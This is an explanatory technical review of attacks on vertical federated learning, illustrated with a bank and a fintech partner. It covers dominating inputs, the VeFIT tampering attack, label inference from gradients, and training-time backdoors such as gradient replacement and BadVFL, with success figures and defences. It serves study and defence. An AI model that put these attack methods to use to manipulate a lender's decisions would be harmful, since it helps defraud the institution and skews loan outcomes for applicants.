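The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. As *s* falls towards minus infinity, every total moves into the flat part on the left, so the average score and average slope approach zero, and so does the variance. For any positive ε, some value of *s* brings the variance below ε. The last row of the table above shows the same effect at the right end, where all the probabilities are just below 1.

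The proof has three premises. The attacker's features must have nonzero weight in the model, or they couldn't affect its output. The attacker must be able to send arbitrarily large values. And the other party's data must follow a distribution that a mixture of normal curves can approximate, which lets Pang and colleagues write an explicit formula for the variance. The third premise matters least, because the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so a large enough shift makes the score nearly constant for any fixed distribution.

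For split networks, the proof covers only top models with a single layer and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. If the attacker contributes −4 and the other party between −3 and 3, every total is negative, so the output is always zero and has no variance. If the attacker contributes 4 instead, the totals range from 1 to 7 and ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the output still varies. The attacker can therefore force a score to zero, but the proof doesn't show that the attacker can make the model predict a chosen class, because the prediction also depends on the scores for the other classes.

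Both cases depend mainly on unbounded inputs. A real deposit can't be infinite, but a passive party can avoid such limits by writing the embedding itself, as the previous section explained. The bank can still clip large values when it receives them, in which case the argument fails.

Pang and colleagues offer a second proof for inputs confined to a fixed range. For logistic regression, it caps the variance at q − q²/K, where *K* is the number of normal curves in the mixture and *q* is a ceiling on the average score that any permitted input can produce. With two or more curves, this cap falls below a small ε only if *q* is about as small as ε. The average score would then be close to zero whatever the attacker sent, as it would be for a lender that refuses almost everyone. Meeting this condition guarantees an ADI, but the condition is far too strict for an ordinary model to meet. For split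 networks, the result again depends on whether the limits satisfy an inequality.

Bounded ADIs don't always exist. In the worked example, with each number capped at 1, the fintech firm controls at most 83% of the cases and can't reach either threshold. A bank has to measure its own system to find out whether bounded ADIs exist there.

Neither proof covers tree-based systems. Pang and colleagues expect that a malicious party in such a system could easily steer predictions for cases that reach its branching questions, but could not dominate predictions for cases that never reach them.

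### How often the attack succeeds

Pang and colleagues tested an attacker that can't see the other party's model or training data. It looks for an input that produces a chosen class with as many of the other party's records as possible and reduces those records' influence on the score. It knows which record each request concerns, sees the joint results, and has a small sample of the other party's inputs.

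The sample had only 20 records, or 0.03% of the images in MNIST, but it was enough to produce inputs that dominated at least 95% of the other party's test data. A sample this small is enough because the alterations that work for different records point in similar directions. When Pang and colleagues rebuilt the alterations from only the five strongest directions, the altered inputs still dominated over 80% of the other party's inputs on MNIST and almost all of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

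The next table gives the success rate, meaning the share of the attacker's own test inputs that it turned into ADIs, not the share of predictions that went wrong. The attacker had to keep its changes within the normal variation of each feature.

| Dataset | Honest inputs that dominate (95%) | Attack success (95%) | Attack success (99%) | Attack success without the sample (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
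| Credit | 25.0% | 54.1% | 41.1% | 54.0% |
| Vehicle | 0.86% | 87.1% | 60.0% | 57.2% |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.00% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 14.9% |
| MNIST | 0.87% | 33.9% | 4.85% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.63% | 91.3% | 43.8% | 69.3% |

The Vehicle data are measurements of vehicle outlines. In NUS-WIDE, one party holds features of web images and the other holds the accompanying text. The sixth task, answering questions about images, used a stricter test, which an image passed only if it controlled the answers to all of its questions. With the attack, 10.9% of images passed, compared with 0.80% of honest images.

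On Credit, the closest match to the bank's problem, the attack roughly doubled an already high rate. The rate rose much more steeply on MNIST, but only about one input in twenty passed the 99% threshold. Removing the limits on the changes raised success at the 95% threshold to 99.0% on Credit and 78.8% on MNIST, which is expected, since the proof uses unbounded inputs.

Obtaining the sample is a practical obstacle. Pang and colleagues imagine a small group of users who conspire with the attacker, submit data to the other party and tell the attacker what they submitted. Some of these records must differ only slightly from one another, so the conspirators have to change their existing data or open new accounts. This would be easier on a shopping website than at a bank that checks incomes and identities, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough investigation of users' data might expose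 the scheme. The last column of the table shows results for a version that needs only the range of the other party's inputs. It did as well as the sample-based version on Credit and worse on the other four datasets. An attacker with no information about the other party's data could not produce ADIs.

Adding parties weakens the attack, because each party then holds a smaller part of the data. In tests where the attacker could also use the internal gradients of the other parties' models, success at the 95% threshold on MNIST fell from 34.5% with two parties to 9.4% with three and 3.2% with five. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 98.9% to 51.2% and 49.3%. The typical real system has only two parties, so most deployments would benefit little from this effect.

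The attacker may also profit without caring about any particular decision. Pang and colleagues estimated what each party would earn if it were paid according to how much its data influenced each prediction. The attacker's share rose from 0.457 with honest inputs to 0.856 with ADIs on Credit, and from 0.492 to 0.859 on NUS-WIDE. These are estimates under one possible rule, since the platforms they tested had no payment module. The same rule would also rightly pay more to an honest party whose data was decisive.

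### Looking for dominating inputs before an attacker does

Fuzz testing finds faults in software by feeding a program many altered inputs. The tester keeps any input that reveals new behaviour and alters it further. Pang and colleagues adapted this method to look for ADIs. Their method randomly varies one party's inputs, and for each attempt the other party reports a single number measuring how much its own data influenced the result. The search keeps the inputs that lower this number.

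Over 92 hours, the searches found 2,320 adversarial dominating inputs (ADIs), 1,689 at the 95% threshold and 631 at the 99% threshold. Some may be counted twice, because any input that passes the 99% threshold also passes the 95% one. The searches started from 500 or 1,000 ordinary inputs, depending on the dataset. On MNIST, 1,000 starting inputs led to 113 ADIs at the 95% threshold in 12 hours.

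The bank can use such counts to confirm that dominating inputs exist and to find examples to study, but the counts don't measure the chance of an attack. They depend on how long the search runs and where it begins. The test also requires both parties to cooperate. The bank must report its influence score honestly, and has every reason to, but the test also runs on the fintech firm's side of the model, and a firm that planned to cheat could refuse or take part half-heartedly.

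*Adversarial training*, which teaches a model to classify deliberately altered inputs correctly, made the model more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples but did little to stop ADIs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, its success rate at the 95% threshold fell from 34.5% to 33.4% on MNIST and rose from 87.6% to 96.0% on Credit.

Retraining the model on ADIs that the bank had already found worked better. In a preliminary experiment by Pang and colleagues, it stopped 64.2% of known ADIs from dominating on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They doubt that it would prevent new ADIs. Retraining gives the honest party more influence, so that party could dominate more easily if it later turned dishonest. This risk may be acceptable in a two-party system where the bank holds the top model, because the bank already makes the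 final decision. It would be less acceptable among several suppliers, any of which might cheat.

The results for uneven splits suggest that a simpler precaution is to avoid giving one partner most of the useful features. Pang and colleagues recommend a roughly equal split, but businesses can't always choose one because they look for partners to obtain information they lack.

### Tampering after honest training

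An ADI gives the attacker the prediction it chooses, though the input may be unusual. *VeFIT*, an attack by Huang and colleagues that begins only after the model is deployed, aims to cause wrong predictions using embeddings close to those an honest party would send.

These two aims conflict. In the worked example, the fintech firm needs to raise the total by 2 to reach the approval threshold. With two weights of 1, the smallest sufficient change adds 1 to both numbers, which moves the embedding by √2, or about 1.41. In general, the smallest sufficient move is the gap divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. With sixteen weights of 1, the firm could add 0.125 to each number and move the embedding by only 0.5. A change too small to stand out in any one position can therefore reverse a decision when the embedding has many numbers.

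The attacker doesn't know the top model's weights, so it trains a *surrogate*, a substitute top model that predicts labels from the attacker's embeddings alone. Huang and colleagues used a two-layer network, trained on the 10% of labels that they assume the attacker has inferred. The surrogate doesn't need the same structure as the real top model, because the attack needs only a rough estimate of the boundaries between classes, but the attack did the most damage when both models had the same number of layers.

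With the surrogate, the attacker prepares one alteration to its data and one to its bottom model before any requests arrive. It applies the same pair to every record it chooses to attack, so it can answer as quickly as an honest party. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with every record attacked:

| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
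| Credit card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

The first two are yes-or-no tasks, and accuracy on both fell to about half. An attacker with full control over each result could have made nearly every answer wrong. An alteration that pushed most cases towards the same answer could also produce about 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, but the accuracy figures can't confirm that this happened. They also combine missed fraud with honest payments that the bank declined, and a bank would want to know which error it was making.

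A firm that attacked every record would also reveal itself once the true outcomes came in. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually as the share of attacked records grew. If the firm tampered with a random tenth of the card payments, and each was affected as in the full attack, overall accuracy would fall only to about 93%. Existing detectors did little better than chance at spotting the altered embeddings, as a later section describes.

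The surrogate has no access to the bank's data, which limits what the attacker can learn from it. If the fintech firm's data alone are weak predictors of the outcome, the surrogate would have little to learn, and the real top model would probably give the firm's embedding little weight. VeFIT should therefore work best against a bank that depends heavily on its partner, and ADIs are also easiest to find in that case.

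### Does a passive party see the predictions?

The attacker that Pang and colleagues tested adjusts its input by observing the joint predictions, which the coordinator in their design sends to both participants. They describe this sharing as common in vertical systems. But in their diagram of a typical system, the participant that later becomes the attacker also holds the labels. A label holder would naturally receive the predictions, so the diagram is weak evidence that a passive party would.

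Zhao and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that giving an attacker access to the top model's scores for each class directly contradicts the setting, because passive parties have no access to the top model. Yet one step in their proposed practical attack workflow is possible only if the attacker receives responses after deployment, because it sends manipulated queries and observes the responses to work out what each class means.

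The two positions are easier to reconcile if "seeing the prediction" can mean different things. The bank might return the exact probability, only the decision, or nothing. Zhao and colleagues object to visible scores, and their own workflow might need only visible decisions, although they don't specify what the attacker would observe. Pang and colleagues' method needs more than decisions because it estimates how the score responds to small changes in the data, and "approved" or "refused" stays the same under most small changes.

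Luo and colleagues give the scores only to the active party, but they assume an adversary made up of that party and several passive ones, which could presumably share the scores. *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes a setting in which even the active party doesn't receive the scores for the people whose features it wants to infer. The active party estimates the missing scores and, in some of the tests, does almost as well as with the real ones. That attack is on privacy, but the VeFIT attacker manages without scores in much the same way.

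Showing predictions to the fintech firm is therefore better treated as the bank's choice than as a fixed property of vertical federated learning. Keeping the scores private makes Pang and colleagues' search much harder. Even with visible scores, the search would be slow, because the bank starts each calculation when someone applies for a loan. The fintech firm can't run the joint model at will, so trying many altered inputs would take many applications from conspirators.

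Keeping the scores private would not stop VeFIT. Huang and colleagues state that their attacker relies on what it learned during training, so it doesn't need to query the deployed model. It does need to know the labels, which Zhao and colleagues consider equally unrealistic.

In logistic regression with a fixed sum, the fintech firm can manipulate the prediction without scores from the bank or a surrogate model. It calculates its own contribution and knows the usual range, so it can send 10 instead of 1. It only has to know whether a higher number helps or harms the applicant.

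## How a party without labels can infer them

With a trained top model, the fintech firm usually has to learn from examples which embeddings lead to approval, so it needs to find out which customers repaid. Training the surrogate model in VeFIT requires labels. To link a trigger to the answer "repaid", the firm needs to identify some customers who repaid, which is why *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats label inference as a prerequisite for targeted backdoors.

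The bank never sends the labels, but it uses them to calculate every gradient, and the fintech firm trains its bottom model on those gradients. The firm can therefore try to infer the labels from the gradients or from the embeddings that its trained bottom model produces.

### Reading labels from the sign of a gradient

Labels are easiest to recover when the bank simply adds the parties' outputs. Suppose the bank sorts loans into three classes: repaid on time, repaid late and never repaid. Each party sends one score per class. The bank adds the scores and turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the score of class *i* is

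- pᵢ − 1 if *i* is the true class
- pᵢ if it is not

If the totals are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For a customer who repaid late, the bank returns (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so only the true class's number is negative.

Fu and colleagues call this the direct label inference attack. The attacker follows the protocol and needs no labelled records, but it must receive a separate gradient for each customer. The attack recovered every training label in all six datasets they tried, including one with 100 classes. Giving some classes more weight in the loss doesn't stop the attack, because a positive weight doesn't change the signs of the gradient. The attacker can't label new applicants this way, since it receives no gradient for them, but it can use the recovered labels as examples in other attacks.

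### Gradients from a trained top model

With a trained top model, the gradient for a yes-or-no task becomes (p − y) × s, where *s* is the slope of the top model's total with respect to the embedding. In the worked example, *s* is (1, 1) for every customer, so the two possible gradients are −0.881 (1, 1) and 0.119 (1, 1). They point in opposite directions, and the first is about seven times as long as the second. With several layers, *s* varies from customer to customer, which could make the two groups harder to tell apart.

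*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* explains why the groups usually remain separate. The factor p − y is negative for every customer who repaid and positive for every customer who didn't. If the slopes for any two customers are less than 90 degrees apart, their gradients are less than 90 degrees apart when the customers belong to the same class and more than 90 degrees apart when they don't. This condition held throughout the training runs examined on Criteo, an online advertising dataset.

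The length of the gradient depends on how wrong the model's prediction is. In advertising, people with no interest in a product never buy it, but interested people buy only some of the time. The model therefore seldom gives a buyer a high probability of buying, so buyers' gradients tend to be longer than non-buyers'.

The paper measures leakage by the chance that an attacker's score ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The attack using gradient length scored above 0.9 on Criteo, and the one using gradient direction scored 1, but the direction attack was given the gradient of one record known to be positive.

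These results cover only yes-or-no tasks. When Liu, Xu and colleagues retested an attack that sorts gradients into classes, its accuracy on MNIST, which has ten classes, was very low and sometimes worse than guessing, even with a single passive party. The bank's problem has two classes, so the advertising result is more relevant to it.

### Completing the bottom model

Fu and colleagues also proposed two attacks on the trained bottom model, and much of the later research builds on them. The bottom model turns customer data into numbers that help predict repayment. The fintech firm can add a few layers to produce a label, then tune the extended model on a handful of customers whose labels it knows and many whose labels it doesn't. This *passive* attack, also called model completion, doesn't alter the joint training. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the few labels it needs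 from its own employees.

In the *active* version, the firm also trains its bottom model differently, taking larger steps when successive gradients point in similar directions and smaller steps when they conflict. Its embeddings become useful sooner, so the top model relies on them more, and the bottom model encodes more information about the labels.

The table shows the four datasets on which Fu and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy. CINIC-10 is similar to CIFAR-10 but larger, and Yahoo Answers contains text to be sorted by topic. The joint model's accuracy is its accuracy on new records.

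| Dataset | Labels known to attacker | Joint model | Passive attack, training records | Active attack, training records | Passive attack, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.80% | 80.24% | 84.84% | 62.99% |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 73.69% | 72.06% | 78.18% | 54.40% |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 71.67% | 63.35% | 64.24% | 63.70% |
| Criteo | 100 | 71.32% | 68.28% | 68.79% | 67.85% |

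On the image datasets, the attack did much better on training records than on new ones. This limits its use for labelling new applicants, but a firm that wants to plant a backdoor needs the labels of training records.

To measure how much the joint training contributed, Fu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with an untrained bottom model. With the same 40 labels, accuracy on the training records was 16.98%, compared with 80.24% for the jointly trained model. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of joint training, because they left out a step of the learning method that creates extra examples by altering images, and an attacker working from scratch would want to use it. But that omission alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

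The active attack raised label-inference accuracy by about six percentage points on CINIC-10 but only half a point on Criteo. It lowered the joint model's performance by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on Criteo, so the bank would have little reason to suspect an attack.

A firm with few useful features can't infer much about the labels. On Criteo, the passive attack hardly worked when the attacker held 12.5% of the features, although the active attack still reached about 60%. On a set of breast tissue images, the active attack weakened as the number of parties grew to ten, but it recovered most of the loss when the attacker added two sets of features that belonged to other parties. A fintech firm might strengthen its attack in a similar way if it also knew its customers' incomes, which the bank was supposed to supply.

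### Where the label information sits

Liu, Xu and colleagues explain the success of these attacks differently. They argue that bottom models mostly learn the structure of the data, while the top model does most of the mapping from that structure to labels. If so, an attack on a bottom model works only when the data already fall into groups that match the labels, as pictures of ten different digits do.

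Their first piece of evidence is an estimate of the *mutual information* between the labels and each layer's output, for five image datasets. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The highest value in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest in the bottom model. As they divided the features among more passive parties, the information in each party's embedding fell, and the top model had to compensate.

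They also offer a proof that mutual information with the labels increases with depth, but it doesn't show this for a single party's bottom model. An embedding calculated from a customer's deposit and online purchases can't contain more information about repayment than the deposit and purchases do. In the proof, the increase from one layer to the next is a term that equals zero when a layer is a fixed function of its input, as in an ordinary trained network, so the proof allows the information to stay the same at every layer. The measured rise may instead mean that the information becomes easier for an estimator to find in deeper layers, which would still matter to an attacker with only 40 labels.

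The main experiment, *task reassignment*, uses the same images but changes the classification task. One new MNIST task is to classify digits as odd or even. One for CIFAR-10 merges the ten classes into five, such as cats with dogs and airplanes with ships. Liu, Xu and colleagues retrained the joint model for each new task, kept its accuracy within about two percentage points of the original, and repeated the attacks. The model completion attack's score on MNIST fell from 93.90% for digits to 18.66% for odd and even.

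That fall comes almost entirely from the scale. Guessing is right 10% of the time with ten digits and 50% of the time when the choice is odd or even, so the reported score is the odd-or-even accuracy divided by 50% and multiplied by 10%. A perfect attack would score only 20%. Undoing the conversion gives an accuracy of 93.3%, almost the same as for the original digits.

The last two columns of the next table use a different scale, where guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100% for any number of classes. The clustering attack groups embeddings that are close to one another.

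| Attack and new task | Original accuracy | New accuracy as reported | New accuracy unconverted | Original score, 0–100% scale | New score, 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, MNIST odd/even | 93.90% | 18.66% | 93.30% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Clustering, MNIST odd/even | 85.54% | 17.00% | 85.00% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| Completion, CIFAR-10 in five groups | 29.62% | 23.52% | 47.04% | 21.8% | 33.8% |
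| Clustering, CIFAR-10 in five groups | 18.66% | 17.29% | 34.58% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

On this scale, the attacks did somewhat worse on MNIST and somewhat better on CIFAR-10, which doesn't support the claim that their high accuracy is "largely an illusion". However, the clustering attack failed on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where its converted score fell from 20.50% to 9.56%. Any converted score below 10% on that dataset is worse than guessing, regardless of the number of new classes.

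Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that the mutual information between the images and the labels fell along with the attack scores. But it has to fall when classes merge, because merging ten equally common classes into two reduces the information a label can carry from 3.32 bits to at most one.

A better test of where label information sits comes from their experiments on the *cut layer*, the point where the bottom model ends and the top model begins. Here the task stays the same, so the scale does too. They moved the cut three layers closer to the input, which gave the bank more of the network:

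| Dataset | Completion before | Completion after | Clustering before | Clustering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.46% | 93.90% | 94.72% | 85.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.22% | 29.20% | 37.93% | 18.66% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.75% | 26.48% | 44.31% | 13.78% |
| SVHN | 83.94% | 64.53% | 72.96% | 20.50% |
| Traffic signs | 79.82% | 64.65% | 55.50% | 36.33% |

Labels are thus easier to recover from layers near the output, and a shallow bottom model is less useful to an attacker. Fu and colleagues had already written that a bottom model's value to an attacker depends partly on how close it is to the final prediction. They used deep bottom models and top models of only three or four layers, which favoured their attack.

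The 2026 paper's warning about natural groups is still relevant to lending. A fintech firm's customers may fall into clear groups by age or shopping habits that have little to do with repayment. An attacker who relies on clusters alone could easily sort customers by those traits instead of by repayment. An attacker with some labelled customers can use model completion to look for other patterns.

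### Knowing which group is which

Suppose the fintech firm has correctly separated customers who repaid from those who didn't. It still has to work out which group is which. Experiments can make this step look easier than it is by giving the attacker some labels. Fu and colleagues provided labelled records in their model-completion tests, and the direction test on Criteo included a gradient known to come from a buyer. Even the sign of a summed gradient identifies only a class's position, such as second, so the firm still needs to know what the bank means by that class.

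If the two groups are accurate, a firm can label both using one customer whose outcome it knows. With more classes, a firm that wants to force a single prediction still needs to identify only the group for that prediction.

The sizes of the groups may also reveal which label each group has. Most borrowers repay, so the larger group is probably the one that repaid. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* makes the same point about advertising, where the share of people who buy is rarely above 30%. In the invented table at the start, two customers repaid and two didn't, so group size would not help.

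Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, propose a way to match clusters to classes without labelled records or known class proportions. The attacker clusters its own data, tries every way of assigning class names to the clusters, and trains a simulated model for one round on each assignment. It then picks the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real gradient from the first round of joint training. This takes two simulations for two classes but 3,628,800 for ten. A version that handles two clusters at a time reduces the number for ten classes to 190.

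On a breast cancer dataset with a trained top model and neural networks, the similarity was 0.871 for the correct assignment and −0.695 for the wrong one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The method correctly labelled more than 90% of that dataset and 82.8% of MNIST images in the ten-class test.

The attack works only if the attacker knows how many classes there are and has data that forms clusters matching the labels. Jiang and colleagues say a passive party often knows the number of classes because it already needs information about the training. With a trained top model, the attacker must also know the sign of the model's starting weights, which Jiang and colleagues made positive in both the real and the simulated top models.

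In the worked example, if the bank's weights for the fintech firm were (−1, −1) instead of (1, 1), the total would be −4 and the probability 0.018. For a customer who repaid, the gradient would be (0.018 − 1) × (−1, −1), or 0.982 (1, 1). From this positive gradient, a firm that assumed positive weights would wrongly conclude that the customer hadn't repaid. Neural networks usually start with a random mix of positive and negative weights, so the attacker can't safely assume they are positive.

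The method's results on loan data are also weaker than they look. Its accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 94.0%, but one class was about ten times as common as the other, so an attacker who gave every customer the common label would be right about 91% of the time without identifying anyone in the rare class.

The bank can make it harder for the attacker to work out which label belongs to which group by secretly swapping the labels before training and swapping the predictions back afterwards. Jiang and colleagues found that their attack then did no better than guessing when the classes were balanced and the attacker had no labelled records. The swap should not reduce accuracy, because the task is no harder to learn. But the records still form the same groups, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a few labelled records or a large difference in group size would reveal the swap. Because of the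 difference in group size, a bank whose customers mostly repay would get little protection.

### What defences cost

The bank can also change the gradients before returning them. Fu and colleagues tested this against the direct attack on CIFAR-10, which recovers every label when there is no defence:

| Change to the gradient | Joint model accuracy | Labels recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Light random noise | 83.18% | 49.06% |
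| Ten times as much noise | 71.91% | 24.52% |
| Keep only the largest quarter of the values | 80.49% | 92.45% |
| Combine noise with selection | 82.16% | 38.91% |
| Round values to coarse steps | 74.71% | 93.99% |

Adding noise to the gradients helps hide the labels because it flips signs. Keeping only the largest gradient values protects the labels much less, because the negative value that reveals the label is often among the largest, as −0.755 was in the three-class example.

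The same defences worked poorly against the active attack on the bottom model. On CIFAR-10, rounding cut the attack's accuracy to about 25% but also reduced the joint model's accuracy from 81.39% to around 60%. The combined method reduced the joint model's accuracy to around 40% for the same effect on the attack. The gradients that make the fintech firm's bottom model useful to the bank also make it reveal labels, so it is hard to weaken the attack without making the joint model less accurate.

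Noise can be more efficient if the bank shapes it to hide the difference between the classes. Marvell, the method proposed in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, chooses the noise for each class so that the two sets of gradients overlap as much as possible within a fixed noise budget. If ε measures how far the two noisy distributions still differ (the sum of their Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions), then for ε below 4, no method of scoring single gradients can rank the classes correctly more often than

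½ + √ε/2 − ε/8

For ε = 0.04, this limit is 0.595, close to guessing. On skin cancer images, the direction attack still scored above 0.9 with high levels of ordinary noise, while Marvell reduced its score to about 0.6 with a better balance between privacy and accuracy. More noise still slows training and can make the final model worse. The limit applies only to one gradient at a time, and the paper leaves open whether an attacker could do better by also using earlier gradients for the same customer.

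Other defences obscure the labels before the bank calculates the gradients. Liu, Zou and colleagues' confusional autoencoder replaces each label with misleading probabilities. In *KDk: A Defense Mechanism Against Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Arazzi, Nicolazzo and Nocera (2024) have the bank train a "teacher" model to estimate the probability of every class for each record. KDk then groups the *k* most likely classes so that the attacker can't easily tell which is correct, and the joint model trains on the result. Arazzi and colleagues report that the performance of label inference attacks fell by as much as 60% or more, while the joint model's accuracy was "almost unaltered". This approach suits tasks with many classes. If the only classes are "repaid" and "not repaid", a group of two would contain both, and making them equally likely would leave the joint model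 nothing to learn from the labels.

Of the reported defences, moving the cut layer reduces accuracy the least. In tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, a shift of three layers changed the joint model's accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points, usually upwards. It also made the other defences they tried more effective, including gradient noise and the confusional autoencoder. They call it a zero-overhead defence because the whole network stays the same size, although the bank has to run more of it. The fintech firm then has fewer layers to transform its data, so its embeddings keep more of the original customer information, which the bank could try to reconstruct. A firm that wants to protect its customers' privacy therefore has good reason to object to the design that best protects the bank's labels.

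## Backdoors planted during training

Once the fintech firm has worked out which customers repaid, it can plant a backdoor while the bank's model is still in training. It adds a hidden mark, called the trigger, to the embeddings of some of those customers, and the top model learns to associate the trigger with the answer "repaid". This learned association is the backdoor. Months later, the firm adds the same trigger to the embedding of an applicant whom the bank would otherwise refuse, to make the model predict repayment.

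By the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, a backdoor has to meet three conditions:

- Without the trigger, the model is about as accurate as usual.
- With the trigger, the model returns the class that the attacker chose.
- The active party notices nothing unusual, either in training or at inference.

Main-task accuracy measures the first condition, and the attack success rate (ASR) measures the second. In this section, ASR means the share of records with the trigger that the model assigns to the chosen class. An ASR needs a baseline because if the bank would approve 70% of the test applicants anyway, a trigger that did nothing would still score 70%, unless the test excluded those applicants. The third condition is harder to quantify.

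Unless noted otherwise, the success rates below come from the paper that proposed each attack. Later tests under a common set of conditions gave different and often much lower figures, as the next section describes.

### How the top model learns the shortcut

Suppose the fintech firm's embedding in the worked example has a third number, which is normally 0, and the bank's weight for it, *v*, starts at 0. During training, the firm writes a 1 in this position for some customers. After each of them, gradient descent changes the weight by

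change in *v* = step size × (y − p)

The change is upward for every customer who repaid and downward for those who didn't. If the firm marks customers at random, the changes largely cancel out. If it marks only customers who repaid, every change is upward and *v* keeps growing.

How fast it grows depends on the rest of the data. With a step size of 0.5 and every other weight held fixed, ten marked customers who repaid have this effect:

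| What the other data suggest about these customers | Probability of repayment without the mark | *v* after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Repayment is very likely | 0.98 | 0.09 |

In the second case, the model's predictions for these customers were already nearly right. There was little error left to correct, so the model learned almost nothing from the mark.

The applicant in the worked example has a total of −2. If *v* is 1.55, a mark of 1 raises the total to −0.45, and the bank still refuses. The firm can write 2 instead, which raises the total to 1.10 and the probability to 0.75. If *v* is only 0.09, the firm has to write a number above 20, which the bank could easily notice.

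Mistakes about the labels also weaken the link. Suppose the other data suggest nothing either way, and a share *q* of the marked customers really repaid. The upward and downward changes then balance when σ(*v*) = *q*, so the weight settles at

*v* = ln( *q* / (1 − *q*) )

This is 2.20 if 90% of the marked customers repaid, 0.85 if 70% did, and 0 if half did.

If the firm could relabel defaulters as repaid, the model would be badly wrong about these records and would learn the mark quickly. Researchers call this a *dirty-label* attack. A passive party is limited to a *clean-label* attack, in which it marks records that already belong to the class it wants. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes clean-label attacks as much less effective, and the formula for the change in *v* shows why.

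A top model with several layers learns in a similar way, but the mark's effect can also depend on the bank's data, so no single weight measures the backdoor's strength.

### Triggers in the data and in the embedding

The firm can put the trigger in its raw data, for example by giving the marked customers deposits that end in certain digits. The bottom model then has to turn those digits into a difference that the top model can use. A bottom model that has learned to predict repayment would normally ignore them, but the firm runs this model and can train it to react to them. The firm can also write the trigger directly into the embedding, so that the bottom model doesn't have to detect it.

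Bai and colleagues tested triggers in both the raw data and the embeddings. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of consumer credit records, a raw-data trigger that changed a single feature had an attack success rate of 100%, the same as their embedding trigger. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the smallest trigger in the images reached 41.69% and one three times the size reached 98.66%, compared with 92.79% for the embedding trigger. Zhao and colleagues found that embedding triggers can be more effective, but Bai and colleagues' results show that raw-data triggers can also work, although they may have to be large.

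Once the model is in use, an embedding trigger works only if the firm sends a false embedding for the applicant. If the trigger is in the data instead, an applicant could arrange to have exactly the right deposit, and the firm's bottom model would produce the harmful embedding without further interference. A check that only recomputed the embedding from the data would find nothing wrong, because the result would match what the firm sent.

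### Gradient replacement

*Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) describes an early design that places the backdoor in the bottom model. The attacker needs one record that it knows belongs to the target class, but it doesn't need to know the labels of the records with the trigger. It stores the gradient that the active party returns for the known record, and uses it in place of the real gradient whenever a record with the trigger comes up.

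In the worked example, the bank returns a gradient of 0.119 (1, 1) for a customer who didn't repay, which would lower the embedding. The firm instead applies −0.881 (1, 1), the gradient of a customer who did repay. Over many rounds, its bottom model learns to raise the embedding of anyone who has the trigger. Liu, Zou and colleagues later made the same kind of replacement with encrypted gradients, as described earlier.

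This works most easily when the bank adds the parties' outputs with a fixed formula. A trained top model can undo the attack, because customers with these raised embeddings often default and training adjusts the model's weights accordingly. To prevent this, the attacker sends random numbers for the marked customers during training and sends the altered embeddings only at inference.

Liu, Yi and Chen tested the attack with two passive parties and a separate label holder. On MNIST, the trigger was four white pixels, which they added to 600 of the 60,000 training images. On NUS-WIDE, the trigger was a text feature already present in only 152 of the 60,000 training records. Of those, 125 showed animals and 3 showed buildings. The attacker wanted the model to classify all records with this feature as buildings.

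When the top model was a fixed formula, the backdoor succeeded and main-task accuracy stayed high. A trained top model stopped the attack on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE. The paper recommends a trained top model as a defence, and this design also raised main-task accuracy on MNIST from 95.7% to 97.1%. But a bank should not rely on this defence alone, because it failed on NUS-WIDE. Setting the smallest gradient values to zero weakened the backdoor on NUS-WIDE without reducing main-task accuracy.

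### Making the model depend on the trigger

Two different attacks are called BadVFL. The one in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem in the second row of the table above, where the ordinary data already predict the label and the model learns little from the trigger.

The attacker starts with one record it knows belongs to the target class. It looks for others by comparing the directions of their gradients with that of the known record. For each record it finds, it replaces its own data with data from a randomly chosen record, then adds the trigger. In the bank's case, a customer who repaid would appear with the trigger and a random customer's deposit and shopping habits. The trigger is then the only part of the attacker's data for these records that consistently indicates repayment.

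The replacement affects only the attacker's share of the data. If the model can already predict repayment confidently from the bank's own records, it still has little to learn from the trigger.

Xuan and colleagues compared their attack with gradient replacement in a two-party system, with triggers on 1% of the training records:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, Xuan and colleagues' attack | ASR, Xuan and colleagues' attack | ASR, gradient replacement |
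|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.96% | 80.69% | 94.98% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 79.63% | 79.47% | 93.15% | 19.21% |
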